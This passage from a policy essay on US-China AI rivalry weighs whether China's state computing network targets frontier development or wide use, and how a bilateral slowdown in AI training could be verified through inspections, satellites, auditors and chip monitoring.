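But state-directed building did not start this rivalry. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, when private companies did almost all American frontier development. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that these controls, and the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, have fed the race and blocked a shared approach to safety. Supporters reply that a larger lead gives the United States time to be careful. Amodei, for instance, wants to keep the controls while negotiating with China.

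The worst consequence could be a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that a race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Private development could provoke the same fear, but a government could at least tell Beijing that it did not control every company's plans.

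### Is China building for the frontier or for wide use?

The published evidence suggests that China's network is meant mainly to spread the use of AI. Bloomberg reports that planners want AI used widely in public services such as health care, transport and city management, and that manufacturers and hospitals would get cheaper computing. This fits the government's "AI Plus" policy of using AI throughout the economy. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence judged that the main beneficiary would be the economy as a whole rather than AI developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu.

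The network's design suggests the same conclusion. Many customers can share a network of scattered data centres, but a large training run works best with thousands of chips close together. State telecoms firms would run most of the network, while the leading developers are private companies with their own data centres. ByteDance alone was considering spending up to $70 billion on AI.

Yet Bloomberg also describes the plan as part of an ambition to surpass the United States, and quotes an analyst who expects it to help developers improve their models faster. The two aims overlap because chips used to answer hospital queries this year could help train a frontier model next year, if they are powerful enough and an operator gathers them in one place.

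Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A government focused on using AI widely has less reason to fear coming second by a few months, because the benefits depend on hospitals and factories adopting the technology. If Washington mistakes this strategy for a race to superintelligence, it may start one itself.

### Ordering a slowdown and checking it

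If both governments wanted to slow down, direct control of data centres would help them act quickly. China lowered its train speeds 18 days after the Wenzhou crash, whereas an American judge blocked the first pause in deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A state operator could pause training by scheduling other work on its chips. It could restart training just as quickly, so a foreign government would want continuous evidence that it had not.

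Arms-control treaties often fail because it is hard to let inspectors see enough to detect cheating without revealing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw this point from research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that inspection is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and when the technology is separate from the rest of the economy and armed forces, but most AI meets neither condition.

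Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. They expect superintelligence to need the largest data centres, which satellites can find, and suggest adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips. They also advise governments not to put the largest training clusters in the same place as computers that run military AI.

That optimism is less justified now that very large data centres are common, because a satellite image cannot show whether one of them is training a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could split training across sites or use far fewer chips.

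State-run sites would make most of this harder. Officials could classify the work, which would deter whistleblowers and keep out independent auditors. A network that served hospitals, ministries and perhaps the armed forces from the same buildings would mix uses that inspectors need to separate. China's planners already collect usage records that could reveal large training runs, but American officials would have little reason to trust records that Beijing could edit.

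One advantage of a state as host is that it can admit inspectors to its own buildings without passing a law or fighting a company in court. Whether it would depends on what else is at the site. Savannah River, one of the Energy Department's chosen sites, also processes tritium for nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine Chinese inspectors being allowed in. A commercial campus in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be a much easier place to start.

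Inspections should also reveal as little as possible about how advanced each side is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. In a trust dilemma, however, a state takes fewer risks if it knows its rival is keeping its promise. A device or inspector that reported only whether a site had exceeded an agreed limit would provide that reassurance while revealing little about either side's progress.

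Joint ownership could make checking easier still, because each member could place its own staff inside. Forethought has since compared several designs for an international AGI project, including one based on Intelsat, a satellite network that many countries jointly owned and ran commercially. But a coalition led by the United States would probably leave out China, whose promises Washington most needs to check. So far the two governments have pursued a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced steps to set up in September 2026. The hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't let either side see inside the other's data centres.
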